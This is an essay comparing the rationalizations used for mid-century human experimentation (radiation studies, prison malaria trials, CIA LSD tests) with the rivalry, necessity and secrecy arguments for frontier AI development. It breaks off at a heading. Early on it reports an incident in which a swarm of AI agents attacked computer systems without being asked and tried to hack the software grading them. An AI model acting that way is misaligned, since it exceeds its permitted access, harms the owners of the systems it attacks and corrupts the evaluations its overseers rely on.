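# Parallels between the rationalizations of mid-century research abuse and the justifications for frontier AI development

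## What is being compared, and how to tell a justification from a rationalization

Research abuse here means experiments that exposed people to harm or risk without their valid consent, or to risks that the purpose of the work could not justify. Physicians and scientists at respected institutions ran such experiments between the 1940s and the early 1970s. They and their sponsors argued that the work was necessary, that an enemy would get there first, that the harm would have happened anyway, that they knew best how to do the work safely, and that openness would do damage. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now give reasons of the same form for moving fast and for limiting what outsiders may examine. This resemblance alone doesn't show that the companies' reasons are rationalizations, because a sound argument can have the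 same form as an excuse. But it makes the old cases, whose files are now largely open, useful practice in telling the two apart.

### The two records

The American government's radiation research is one well-documented part of the mid-century record. In 1994 President Clinton appointed fourteen private citizens to investigate it as the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. Their *ACHRE Report* identifies nearly 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974. Staff at government agencies, universities and hospitals ran them, mostly to advance medicine and sometimes for defense or space flight. The subjects included healthy volunteers, hospital patients, prisoners and children. Most received tracers, small amounts of radioactive material that let a researcher follow a process through the body, and most of the adults among them probably came to no physical harm. Some patients died soon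 after large doses, though the committee could not establish whether the radiation hastened their deaths. In iodine studies, about 500 children faced a risk above the committee's threshold of one extra cancer per 1,000 people, with 1.3 extra thyroid cancers expected in the whole group. The research also led to medical advances, including the use of radioactive iodine against thyroid cancer.

So the physical harm was less than the word "abuse" might suggest, at least in this part of the record. But physicians in the 1940s and 1950s commonly used patients as research subjects without their knowledge, and therefore without their consent, according to the committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*.

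They did so while rules about consent already existed on paper. Informed consent is agreement by a person who understands the risks and is free to refuse. Its most famous statement is the Nuremberg Code, ten rules for experiments on people that American judges issued in 1947 when they ruled against German physicians who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners. Germany had issued rules of its own in 1931. The Code's first rule makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires legal capacity, a choice free of force and deceit, and enough knowledge of the experiment's purpose, methods and hazards to decide. The ninth lets the subject quit. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) points out that no nation had adopted the whole Code as law half a century after it was issued.

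American agencies wrote consent rules too. The Navy required "informed volunteers" in 1932. In November 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian nuclear agency, called for written informed consent from patients who received substances suspected of being poisonous. In February 1953 the Secretary of Defense adopted the Code's consent principle for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, in a memorandum stamped Top Secret. An unclassified Army directive followed in June, and a 1954 version went out to contractors as a "nonmandatory guide". The Advisory Committee found no evidence that the AEC ever wrote its 1947 terms into its contracts, and concluded that agencies generally did little to carry out their consent rules. Patients had the weakest protection. Researchers who worked with healthy volunteers had a custom of consent dating from the turn of the century, but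 research on patients, as the Advisory Committee explains, grew out of a habit of trusting the doctor.

Review boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, are committees that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. They were introduced piecemeal. From 1946, some researchers who used government radioisotopes had to go before a local committee, which mainly worked to limit physical hazards and did not oversee consent. The Public Health Service did not require a review committee at the institutions it funded until 1966, the year the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher published a list of unethical studies. A federal regulation followed in 1974.

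As of December 2026, a handful of companies build frontier AI, and the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leaders. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and they increasingly help build their own successors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

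AI developers themselves name the dangers of their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He also recounts an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the software grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, equally misdirected, could do catastrophic damage.

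The companies have safety frameworks to guard against such dangers. These are their own published rules for testing models and for deciding when to add safeguards or hold a model back. Astra's hacking ability crossed the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, which required stronger safeguards as a result. Outside review means examination by people who have access to the evidence and whom the reviewed party does not control. The companies' newest step toward this is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in its own pilot. Amodei also argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that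 safety work can keep up.

### The five arguments

- The necessity argument is that a grave harm or a great benefit makes the risky work required.
- The rivalry argument is that an adversary or competitor will gain a dangerous lead unless the work goes ahead.
- The inevitability argument is that the harm, or the work itself, will happen whatever the speaker does.
- The argument for expert self-governance is that decisions about risk belong with the people who do the work, or with their own institutions.
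- The secrecy argument is that letting outsiders see the work, or the evidence about it, would itself do harm.

People rarely offer these arguments one at a time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses most of them in a single sentence explaining why he opposes a halt. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because safe development is possible; if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, it would stop. The sentence appeals to rivalry and necessity, comes close to claiming inevitability with the word "infeasible", and ends with a promise that depends on the company's own judgment. Amodei does not ask for that judgment to be final, since the same essay calls for legislation on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Each argument needs different evidence, so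 a reader who accepts them all because the one about benefits is convincing has not examined the rest.

### Why motive is the wrong test

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to look harder at Anthropic's arguments, but it cannot show that they are wrong, so asking who profits is not enough to sort good reasons from excuses. Karpf's main question, whether the AI industry should be free to police itself, would remain even if everyone in the industry had good motives.

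The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favor an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. A reason can be of one kind without being of the other. In an earlier entry in the same encyclopedia, a character named Galahad busies himself with something pointless because he mistakenly believes it serves his ends. His reasons explain what he does but don't justify it. Conversely, a company may have excellent grounds for testing a new antibiotic even if it does so purely for the money.

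Sincerity doesn't distinguish justifications from rationalizations either. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe Dana, who gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill and wants to keep it. She soon decides that the newspaper seller is a fool, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that everybody keeps the change. On their account, rationalization happens when something like self-interest makes a person favor a conclusion and then biases the search for arguments. Dana has to believe her arguments, at least for the moment, because a deliberate lie would not count as rationalization. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from rationalizing, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that it may make the problem worse.

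They offer two tests: whether you would have stayed about as confident without the argument, and whether the argument would have seemed good enough if you had not wanted the conclusion. Neither test is decisive, they add, because a habitual rationalizer will sometimes find strong reasons. They also warn that quickly accusing other people of rationalizing can itself be a rationalization, a way to avoid listening. That warning probably applies to anyone who compares AI companies with the researchers of the 1950s.

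On this psychological account, even a sound argument can be a rationalization, as Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, explicitly accepts. That may be the right notion for studying minds, but it is awkward for judging a laboratory or a company because it depends on what people were thinking and leaves good arguments under permanent suspicion. A definition based on conduct works better. A justification is a reason that, if its premises are true, supports the particular conduct it is offered for. A rationalization is a reason offered for conduct that it does not support, or for conduct that would have gone ahead even if the reason had been shown false.

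The last clause applies the first of the two psychological tests to behavior instead of belief. Behavior sometimes leaves records, which can show whether the work stopped when its premise collapsed or somebody found a new reason to continue. A reason can meet both definitions if it supports the work but the work would have gone ahead without it. Such work may be fine today, but the danger is that it will continue after the facts change and the reason no longer supports it. Amodei's promise to stop is a claim that Anthropic's conduct does depend on its reasons. StanislavKrym reports that the company decided to delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (roughly, how reliably a model does what its makers intend). That is some evidence for the claim, because six weeks is a significant delay in a close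 race, but it falls far short of testing whether the company would stop.

Calling a reason a rationalization also doesn't necessarily mean blaming the person who gave it. The Advisory Committee judged whether an act was wrong separately from how much blame a person deserved for it, and discussed factors that can lessen the blame for a wrong act.

### Four questions

Any of the five arguments, from either period, can face the same four questions.

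1. Is the factual premise true, and who checked it?
2. Does it support this particular conduct, or only the goal?
3. Did those who bear the risk agree, or did anyone agree on their behalf?
4. Was the reason given openly, and could an outsider have stopped the work?

Premises about rivals, benefits and safety tend to come from the people who want to proceed, so it matters who checked them. But even a true premise may be too weak to justify the conclusion drawn from it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) shares Amodei's concern about losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause, but Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard for an international deal. He would resume only if China proved determined to race, and then as slowly as the race allowed. Their shared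 concern can't settle this disagreement. Evidence could settle it by showing how long it takes to make very capable AI safe (Lifland thinks many years, far longer than the American lead) and whether China would bargain.

Consent is a separate question from how good the reason is. The defense at Nuremberg argued that the experiments were necessary to protect German fliers and soldiers, and that the good of the state came before that of the individual. The judges put consent first, although they still considered benefit relevant, and one of their rules limits risk by the humanitarian importance of the problem. The words "on their behalf" are there because some risks fall on whole populations. The government also released radiation into the environment for research several hundred times, and the Advisory Committee held that individual consent could not apply to those releases. The government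 could still have asked someone with a right to speak for the people downwind.

*Publicity in morality* (2010) traces the idea that moral rules must be fit for public acknowledgment through John Rawls and Kurt Baier to Kant. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the usual defenses of this idea fail. The fourth question, about openness, does not depend on it. A secret reason may be good, and some secrets are worth keeping. But outsiders cannot correct a mistake they cannot see, and seeing it helps little if they have no power to act. The Top Secret memorandum of 1953 is a small example. It contained a sound rule about consent, but the people it protected had no way to read or invoke it.

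The answers can't be added up into a score because each matters in a different way. A reason that supports only the goal is by definition a rationalization when it is used to defend the conduct. An otherwise good argument fails if its premise is false. Missing consent can make the work wrong even when the reason for it is good, and a lack of openness makes it more likely that nobody will catch a false premise in time.

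In an invented case, the manager of a firm that makes mosquito spray orders a night trial over a valley town, saying that fever kills forty people there every year. The number came from the firm's own doctor, and nobody checked the county death register, which lists eleven. Even if the number were forty, it would justify only fighting mosquitoes in the valley, and perhaps spraying, but not starting over people's houses when there is an empty marsh two miles away. The residents did not agree to the trial, and nobody asked the town council. A notice on the church door described the flight as a crop survey, and the county health officer, who could have grounded the aircraft, heard about the trial a week later.

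If the manager lost a daughter to the fever and believes every word he says, the trial still has no better support than before. Suppose instead that he cares only about sales, but the county had confirmed the count, the marsh trial had come first, the council had voted for the spraying after a public hearing, and the health officer could halt the flights at any time. Then he has a justification, even if he gets rich from the spraying. In the first version, suppose he is shown the register and replies that a competitor is going to spray the valley anyway. He may be right, though somebody would have to check that too, but his reply shows that the flights never depended on the forty deaths.

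## Necessity: wartime infection experiments and the promise of AI cures

A need, such as soldiers dying of malaria or parents dying of cancer, can justify a risky act only if the need is grave, the act would meet it, no safer way of meeting it exists, and the burden falls fairly. The gravity of the need is usually the easiest of these to prove, and people who argue from need tend to spend most of their words on it.

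### Infecting people for the war effort

In 1941 President Roosevelt created an office to coordinate American research for the war. Its medical arm, the Committee on Medical Research (CMR), gave more than $24 million to 137 institutions, as Lederer recounts in *The Cold War and Beyond*. The CMR prioritized diseases that troops were likely to catch, but researchers tried many of the new vaccines on civilians, particularly institutionalized children.

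Two Cincinnati physicians, Merlin Cooper and B.K. Rachford, tested a dysentery vaccine on children at the Ohio Soldiers and Sailors Home. They injected different preparations into veins, into muscles and under the skin, and the reactions were severe enough to rule out the vaccine for soldiers. The CMR also paid for dysentery projects at institutions for people with intellectual disabilities in Illinois and New Jersey. Lederer notes that access to a captive population improved a grant application's standing.

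In his influenza trial, Werner Henle vaccinated children in a state institution for the intellectually disabled and residents of a correctional institution for young offenders. Three to six months later, he tried to infect residents by having them breathe a preparation of the virus for four minutes through an aviation oxygen mask. Some of them came down with influenza.

Researchers studying malaria turned to prisons. *Procedures Used at Stateville Penitentiary for the Testing of Potential Antimalarial Agents*, by Alving, Craige and colleagues, describes the research unit that the University of Chicago opened at an Illinois state prison in 1944. The unit worked in the prison hospital by arrangement with the state's Department of Public Safety, and about 500 inmates volunteered. Doctors infected prisoners with a virulent strain of malaria, then tested the effectiveness and side effects of powerful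 drugs. The prisoners' waiver, quoted in Harcourt's *Making Willing Bodies* (2011), absolved the university and included the words "I assume all the risks of this experiment". According to the published version of *Making Willing Bodies*, Alf Alving, who led the project, justified it by saying that the country was losing far more men in the Pacific to malaria than to enemy bullets.

Gonorrhea was a less dramatic threat, but the armed forces lost thousands of man-hours to it. When two investigators proposed infecting prisoners with it to test a preventive treatment, the CMR debated the legality, politics and ethics at length before the experiments began in 1943. Each volunteer received $100, a certificate of merit and a letter of commendation to his parole board.

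So the approval came from the committee that paid for the research and, at Stateville, from the state department that provided the space. In 1942 the CMR's chairman, the pharmacologist Alfred Newton Richards, wrote that wartime demands made human experiments necessary as well as desirable. But where there was any risk, he wrote, researchers should use only volunteers who had heard a full explanation and signed a statement, which would also waive claims for damages. It is hard to see how a child in the Ohio home or a resident of the Illinois institution could have met that standard.

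### The defense at Nuremberg

The Doctors' Trial opened in December 1946 with 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians. German defense lawyers argued that the state had ordered the altitude, cold and seawater experiments at the Dachau concentration camp, and that the war had made them necessary. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Doctors Trial*, several defendants also argued that no international law separated legal from illegal experiments on people, and that their experiments differed little from earlier American ones.

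Robert Servatius, who defended Hitler's personal physician Karl Brandt, used a prosecution witness to draw the comparison with American research. The witness, Werner Leibbrand, was a German psychiatrist and medical historian whom the Nazis had persecuted. Servatius asked him whether 800 prisoners who agreed to an experiment at the same time could be doing so voluntarily, and Leibbrand said no. He also said no when asked whether it was admissible to infect willing prisoners with malaria. Servatius then produced the June 4, 1945, issue of *Life*, with photographs of malaria research on inmates in Georgia, New Jersey and Illinois. Leibbrand didn't change his view. As Shuster explains, the prosecution's own witness had now condemned American research as well as German, and the prosecution had to say under what conditions a risky experiment was permissible.

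The German crimes were far worse than the Stateville experiments. The prisoners shown in *Life* had signed up. *History of Human Challenge Studies* reports that experimenters in the German and Japanese programs used violence to force prisoners to take part, sometimes tortured and murdered the people they had infected, and often had no sound scientific plan. *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism* counts 1,091 confirmed victims of malaria research at Dachau alone. For Nazi experiments as a whole, *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* gives at least 15,000 confirmed victims and a likely total of more than twice that. Servatius was trying to lessen his client's guilt by pointing to what others had done. That doesn't work as a defense, but it could still raise a fair question about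 Stateville.

### Ivy's reply

The prosecution answered through Andrew Ivy, a leading American physiologist whom the American Medical Association (AMA) had nominated as an adviser. The Advisory Committee's *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial* points out that Ivy's own war work had covered some of the same subjects as the Dachau experiments, including high altitude and drinkable seawater. He also knew the Stateville project firsthand.

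Ivy accepted that need mattered. He testified that malaria was an important scientific problem and that the American experiments on 800 or more prisoners were "absolutely justified", even with some danger to life, because the men had volunteered after hearing the hazards. He rejected Leibbrand's view that a prisoner cannot volunteer, saying that in a democracy a prisoner can say yes or no without fear of punishment. But he said there was no justification for killing five people to save five hundred, and he agreed with Leibbrand that a physician must refuse a state order to experiment on people, even to save lives, because the subjects would not be volunteers.

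This answered the German defense well but was weaker on Illinois. Under cross-examination, Ivy conceded that the United States had no printed rules for human experiments before December 1946, when the AMA adopted a short set that grew out of his work for the trial, and that a subject might be unable to withdraw from a malaria experiment once infected. Worse, Harkness (1996) found in *Nuremberg and the Issue of Wartime Experiments on US Prisoners* that after the courtroom criticism, Ivy had encouraged the governor of Illinois to set up a committee on prison research and had offered to chair it. He then cited the committee's authority when he testified that the American prison research was ethically ideal, although the committee had never met.

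Ivy had one strong point that the prosecution barely used. The Advisory Committee recounts in *Nuremburg and Research with Patients* that he twice brought up the rules Germany's own interior ministry had issued in 1931, which required consent even from patients. The prosecutor did not follow up either time. Those rules undermined the claim that nobody had drawn a line between permissible and impermissible experiments, whether or not Americans had published rules of their own.

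### What the judgment did with necessity

The judges convicted 16 defendants, sentenced seven of them to death, and acquitted seven others. In the Nuremberg Code, they made necessity a condition for any experiment. Rule 2 requires results "for the good of society, unprocurable by other methods", wording the judges took almost unchanged from Ivy. Rule 3 requires prior animal experiments and knowledge of the disease. Rule 5 forbids experiments in which death or disabling injury is expected, except perhaps when the physicians are also subjects. Rule 6, which limits risk according to the importance of the problem, has no counterpart in Ivy's list.

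These rules forbid needless experiments and require consent, preparation and a limit on the danger even for necessary ones. The German defense depended on the opposite principle, that a large enough emergency overrides the other conditions. *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) argues that the judges did not intend the Code only for the case before them or consider ordinary research exempt. If so, the Code applies to the American studies as well. The influenza trial on institutionalized children fails the consent rule, which requires legal capacity. Stateville is harder to judge because the men signed, but they did so in prison, and Ivy's concession about withdrawal is hard to reconcile with Rule 9, which lets a subject stop. *The Stateville penitentiary malaria experiments* (2013) records that commentators once treated the project as a model of ethical research and later as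 a paradigm of abuse.

The end of the war tested the argument from necessity, because the emergency was over but some of the research continued. Claus Schilling, who ran the malaria experiments at Dachau, tried to continue them after the camp's liberation and pleaded at his trial to go on, this time with volunteers. In the United States, prison research at Stateville and elsewhere stopped only in 1974, according to the University of Utah's *A new look at the Stateville prison malaria experiments*. The Public Health Service had tested infections on prisoners at Terre Haute, Indiana, during the war. When military interest faded, the Service moved its venereal disease research to Guatemala. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* quotes John Mahoney, the program's director, who explained in 1947 that parts of the work were impractical "under postwar conditions in the United States",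 while Guatemalan officials were highly cooperative.

Malaria and syphilis also kill people in peacetime, so continuing the research after the war was not automatically wrong. But losses in the Pacific could no longer be the reason for it. By the definition in the first section, the wartime argument was a rationalization to the extent that the research would have gone ahead without the war, and some of it did continue after the war ended.

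### What a year of delay costs

AI developers also cite disease when they argue that their work is necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits. He has personal reasons for urgency, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

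About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. That is about 0.37% of the 8.2 billion people who would die in an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. By this rough estimate, a year's delay leaves expected deaths among people now alive unchanged if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by about 0.37 percentage points.

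Whether that is a lot depends on the initial risk. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. For somebody who agrees, a year's delay that lowered the chance to 49.6% would be worthwhile. A smaller cut would also be enough, because a 50% chance that the launch kills everyone is also a 50% chance that the cures never arrive. The delay then loses 15 million expected lives, and a cut of about 0.18 points balances it. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% needs the year to remove more than a third of it. If the risk is below 0.37%, no amount of safety work can make up for a year's delay on these terms, so people who think the danger is tiny have good reason to find the argument persuasive.

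The same calculation works for shorter delays. If Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before its next pretraining run pushed every cure back by six weeks, about 3.5 million more people would die, and reducing the risk by about 0.04 percentage points would offset those deaths.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done the most detailed version of this calculation. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and weighed the costs and benefits of speeding up its development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a dangerous operation now, wait for a better surgeon, or refuse and die of the disease. He argues that never building superintelligence isn't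 a safe choice either, because some 170,000 people die every day.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch of superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises that average to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives more expected years than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. This threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would drop to about 33%.

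Never launching is an extreme alternative, and Bostrom goes on to models in which waiting makes AI safer while people keep dying. His appendix gives a formula for the best launch date. Rearranged, and leaving out any discount for distant years, it says to launch once the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Take a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, and the formula then says to launch at just under 19% risk, after about eight months.

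But 2.5% is too high for this purpose. A constant death rate has to be that high if people have 40 years left on average, whereas real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. At 2.5%, about 205 million people would die in the first year, more than three times as many as Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day implies. At the actual rate of about 0.75%, the best wait under the formula lasts until the risk falls to about 6%. That takes about eleven years, or a little less because today's population is getting older. The waits in the basic model are short largely because it assumes a constant death rate.

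In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best course in these models is often to move quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could come too early or push the work toward less careful developers, so that lives are lost to the delay with possibly no gain in safety.

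### What the calculation leaves out

The cures are uncertain. The figure of half of all deaths prevented by AI is only an assumption, and if the true share were a tenth, the break-even cut would be 0.07 points. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, allows that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, and that even very capable AI may have to wait for the physical world to respond. Bostrom similarly argues that AI just short of superintelligence probably wouldn't lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. If the trials are the bottleneck, delaying a model's training by a year might therefore delay the cures by much less than a year.

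Bostrom also restricts *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In the forum discussion under the paper, Oliver Habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that there can be value in working out what follows from various theoretical positions, and said elsewhere in the discussion that he would not argue for the restricted view as the correct one. Another commenter doubted that most people care much about the distant future, given how they save, vote and have children. That dispute is partly about facts, but giving future people any weight can only lower the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay.

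The calculation leaves out consent. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit observed that a surgical patient's own preferences count, whereas here a planner seems to decide when everybody has the operation. He added that people want things that life-years don't measure, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that a patient can use an analysis of the trade-offs and still make the final decision. Haggstrom is much angrier in *Full speed ahead!*, and regards Bostrom's silence on consent as shockingly elitist. He thinks most people would refuse to name any acceptable chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

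### The premises side by side

Nobody sensible disputes that the need was grave in the Pacific or that it is grave in a cancer ward.

It is less clear whether the act meets the need, though the case is stronger for Stateville than for frontier AI. Infecting a man with malaria and giving him a drug tests the drug directly. Even the dysentery trial, which harmed the children used in it, gave the army information it needed. AI companies have to defend training the next, more capable general-purpose model at the present pace, and a cure would still require a long process of laboratory work, trials and manufacturing. Amodei's forecast is about the cures at the end of that process, which more capable AI may well shorten.

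The premise that no safer way exists is the weakest part of the wartime case. Alving and colleagues explained their prison unit by the need for "normal human subjects", which is a reason for using healthy people but not for using prisoners. Soldiers and conscientious objectors also served as subjects in wartime research, so the dysentery and influenza researchers had some choice about whether to use institutionalized children. The children were convenient because they were already in one place. For AI, the safer alternatives include slower progress, specialized medical systems, and research on aging that doesn't depend on superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that a breakthrough in such aging research would make a much longer wait for superintelligence worthwhile, but in his forum replies he describes technical progress on longevity so far as slow.

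The risks and benefits of AI seem more fairly shared than those of the wartime experiments, though still unequally. Prisoners and disabled children bore the wartime risk, and soldiers were meant to benefit. Arthur St. Germaine, a Massachusetts prisoner, died in September 1942 after researchers tested a blood substitute on him. He received a posthumous pardon, and the research grant covered his burial. With AI, everybody would share both the danger and the cures, so each person could in principle gain from the gamble. But the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, as Bostrom shows, while a healthy child could wait decades. The people who build the system may also get a disproportionate share of the profit and glory, a question Bostrom sets aside. And because life expectancy is an average, a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would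 still rate slightly better than 40 years for everyone.

### The four questions

*Is the premise true, and who checked it?* Alving's comparison of malaria with bullets may have been accurate, but he ran the experiments himself, and the assurance that prison research was ideal relied on a committee that had never met. The forecast of cures in 5 to 10 years comes from Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI. He knows the technology and may be right, but nobody can check his forecast yet. Outsiders could check narrower points: which treatments AI has already helped to develop, how far they have got in trials, and how much of the remaining delay a more capable model would remove.

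A pressing need can justify a goal without justifying every means of pursuing it. Malaria justified urgent drug research, and perhaps infecting adult volunteers who were free to leave, but not everything researchers did in its name. The promise of cures supports building medical AI and is a real objection to stopping AI development forever. It gives much less guidance on how fast to go, and Amodei himself describes the benefits at the start of an essay that calls for pacing. A company that cites cures to defend a particular training run or release date still has to show that lives depend on that run or date.

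The children did not agree to bear the risk, but the Stateville men agreed in writing, under conditions that Ivy and Leibbrand judged differently. For the prisoners in the gonorrhea experiments, the letter to the parole board was a considerable inducement. Nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Unanimous consent is impossible, and Haggstrom doesn't demand it, but legislatures and treaties can represent people in a way that a company's expected-value calculation cannot. Ivy's remark about five people and five hundred doesn't settle the matter, because he was talking about sacrificing some people for others, whereas with superintelligence the same people face the risk and stand to gain. That makes the comparison to surgery fairer than its critics allow, although surgeons get consent before they operate.

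*Was the reason given openly, and could an outsider have stopped the work?* The malaria research appeared in *Life*, which is how Servatius could use it. Amodei and Bostrom also publish their arguments, and critics have answered them sharply. Outsiders' power to stop the work was less certain. In 1933 the surgeon general asked Sanford Bates, the director of federal prisons, for volunteers to help find out how a form of encephalitis spread. Bates refused because prisoners were in no position to consent freely. Ten years later, during the war, the gonorrhea experiments went ahead. Bostrom similarly says that the value of AI safety tests depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

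## Rivalry: Cold War drug experiments and the AI race with China

The rivalry argument depends on a claim about a rival's work, which is usually secret, so it is harder to check than a count of malaria deaths. In the early 1950s, American intelligence officers believed that the Soviet Union and China had learned to control people's minds, possibly with drugs. Over the next decade they drugged Americans without their knowledge and cited the enemy's progress as a reason. In 1956 two doctors working for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that the enemy was relying on old police methods, but the tests continued until 1963.

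### The fear of brainwashing

After World War II, Communist courts in Eastern Europe held a series of trials where prominent prisoners confessed to things they had plainly not done. The best known was the Hungarian cardinal József Mindszenty. A CIA memorandum quoted in *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate* attributed his behavior to "some unknown force", possibly hypnosis. American prisoners of war in Korea later made false confessions too, and a few chose to stay in Communist countries. A reporter who had interviewed Chinese refugees in Hong Kong coined the term "brain washing", which caught on.

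American Cold War drug experiments began partly as an attempt to keep up with the Soviet Union. A U.S. Senate committee that investigated the programs in the 1970s began its account with a 1947 Navy project that responded to reports that the Soviets were getting "amazing results" from truth drugs. The CIA's program followed in 1950, and its stated aims included protecting American personnel from interrogation. LSD caused particular alarm ("We were literally terrified," one officer testified) because the CIA had heard that the Soviet Union had tried to buy the world's supply.

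The defensive purpose soon became secondary. In January 1952 the head of the CIA's medical staff wrote that there was "ample evidence" of Communist interrogators using drugs and electric shock, and that the agency had to take "a more aggressive role". Later that year the CIA moved its program from the office that studied hostile powers' science to its security office. The Senate committee took this to mean that using the techniques now mattered more than studying the enemy.

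MKULTRA, the main program, started in April 1953. Richard Helms, who later became director of the CIA, proposed it as a way to develop drugs for secret operations. He added that the work would show what the enemy might be able to do, which would help the country defend itself against "a foe who might not be as restrained". That argument sets no limit on the research, because anything Americans managed to do to a person would count as knowledge of what the Soviets might do.

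### Tests on strangers

Some of the research used nominal volunteers. At a federal prison for drug addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, inmates signed a general consent form, took hallucinogens, and received the drug of their addiction as a reward.

The CIA's technical staff thought tests on volunteers under a doctor's care were not enough, because an enemy official with LSD in his drink would not know, as a volunteer did, why he felt strange. So from the mid-1950s, Bureau of Narcotics agents drugged unwitting people for the CIA. An agent might meet somebody at random in a bar, invite him to an apartment the CIA paid for, and put the drug in his food or drink while CIA staff watched through a one-way mirror. No doctor examined the subjects first or stood by during the test. Several became ill for hours or days, and at least one went to the hospital.

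The program was supposed to establish how the drugs affected people, but these experiments gave it no reliable way to find out. The CIA inspector general's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963) points out that the narcotics agents were not qualified observers and seldom saw their subjects after the first few hours. If a subject fell ill, the agent could make only guarded inquiries later.

The CIA also tested LSD on its own colleagues. On November 19, 1953, at a meeting of CIA and Army scientists in a Maryland cabin, a CIA officer put LSD into a bottle of Cointreau. About twenty minutes after the others had finished their drinks, Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran the experiment, told them about the drug. One of them was Frank Olson, a civilian germ-warfare specialist employed by the Army, who had drunk about 70 micrograms. He became depressed and paranoid over the following days. His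 companions took him to a New York allergist with no degree in psychiatry, whom they chose because he knew about LSD and had CIA clearance. Early on November 28, Olson fell to his death from a tenth-floor hotel window. According to the National Security Archive, many people, including members of his family, have questioned whether he threw himself out.

The CIA made sure the family received death benefits but did not tell them about the drug. Its general counsel wrote that failing to take reasonable precautions had been "culpable negligence". The director, Allen Dulles, sent Gottlieb a letter criticizing his disregard for the rights of the person drugged, which Gottlieb had to read and hand back. Helms was told to explain that the letter was not a reprimand. On the day Dulles wrote it, the inspector general was reviewing a report on another MKULTRA project, which was partly meant to observe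 "unwitting persons" under questioning after they had been drugged. The Senate committee found no evidence that anyone stopped the project.

The Army gave LSD to more than 1,000 soldiers who had volunteered for chemical warfare experiments, and later interrogated 16 people it had drugged without their knowledge. It went ahead with these field tests partly because of a finding that LSD had never caused lasting harm. The Senate committee thought the CIA might have prevented at least one of the Army's projects by disclosing that someone had died. A man named Blauer also died after researchers at the New York State Psychiatric Institute, working under an Army contract, injected him with a relative of mescaline.

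### Beecher's secret research

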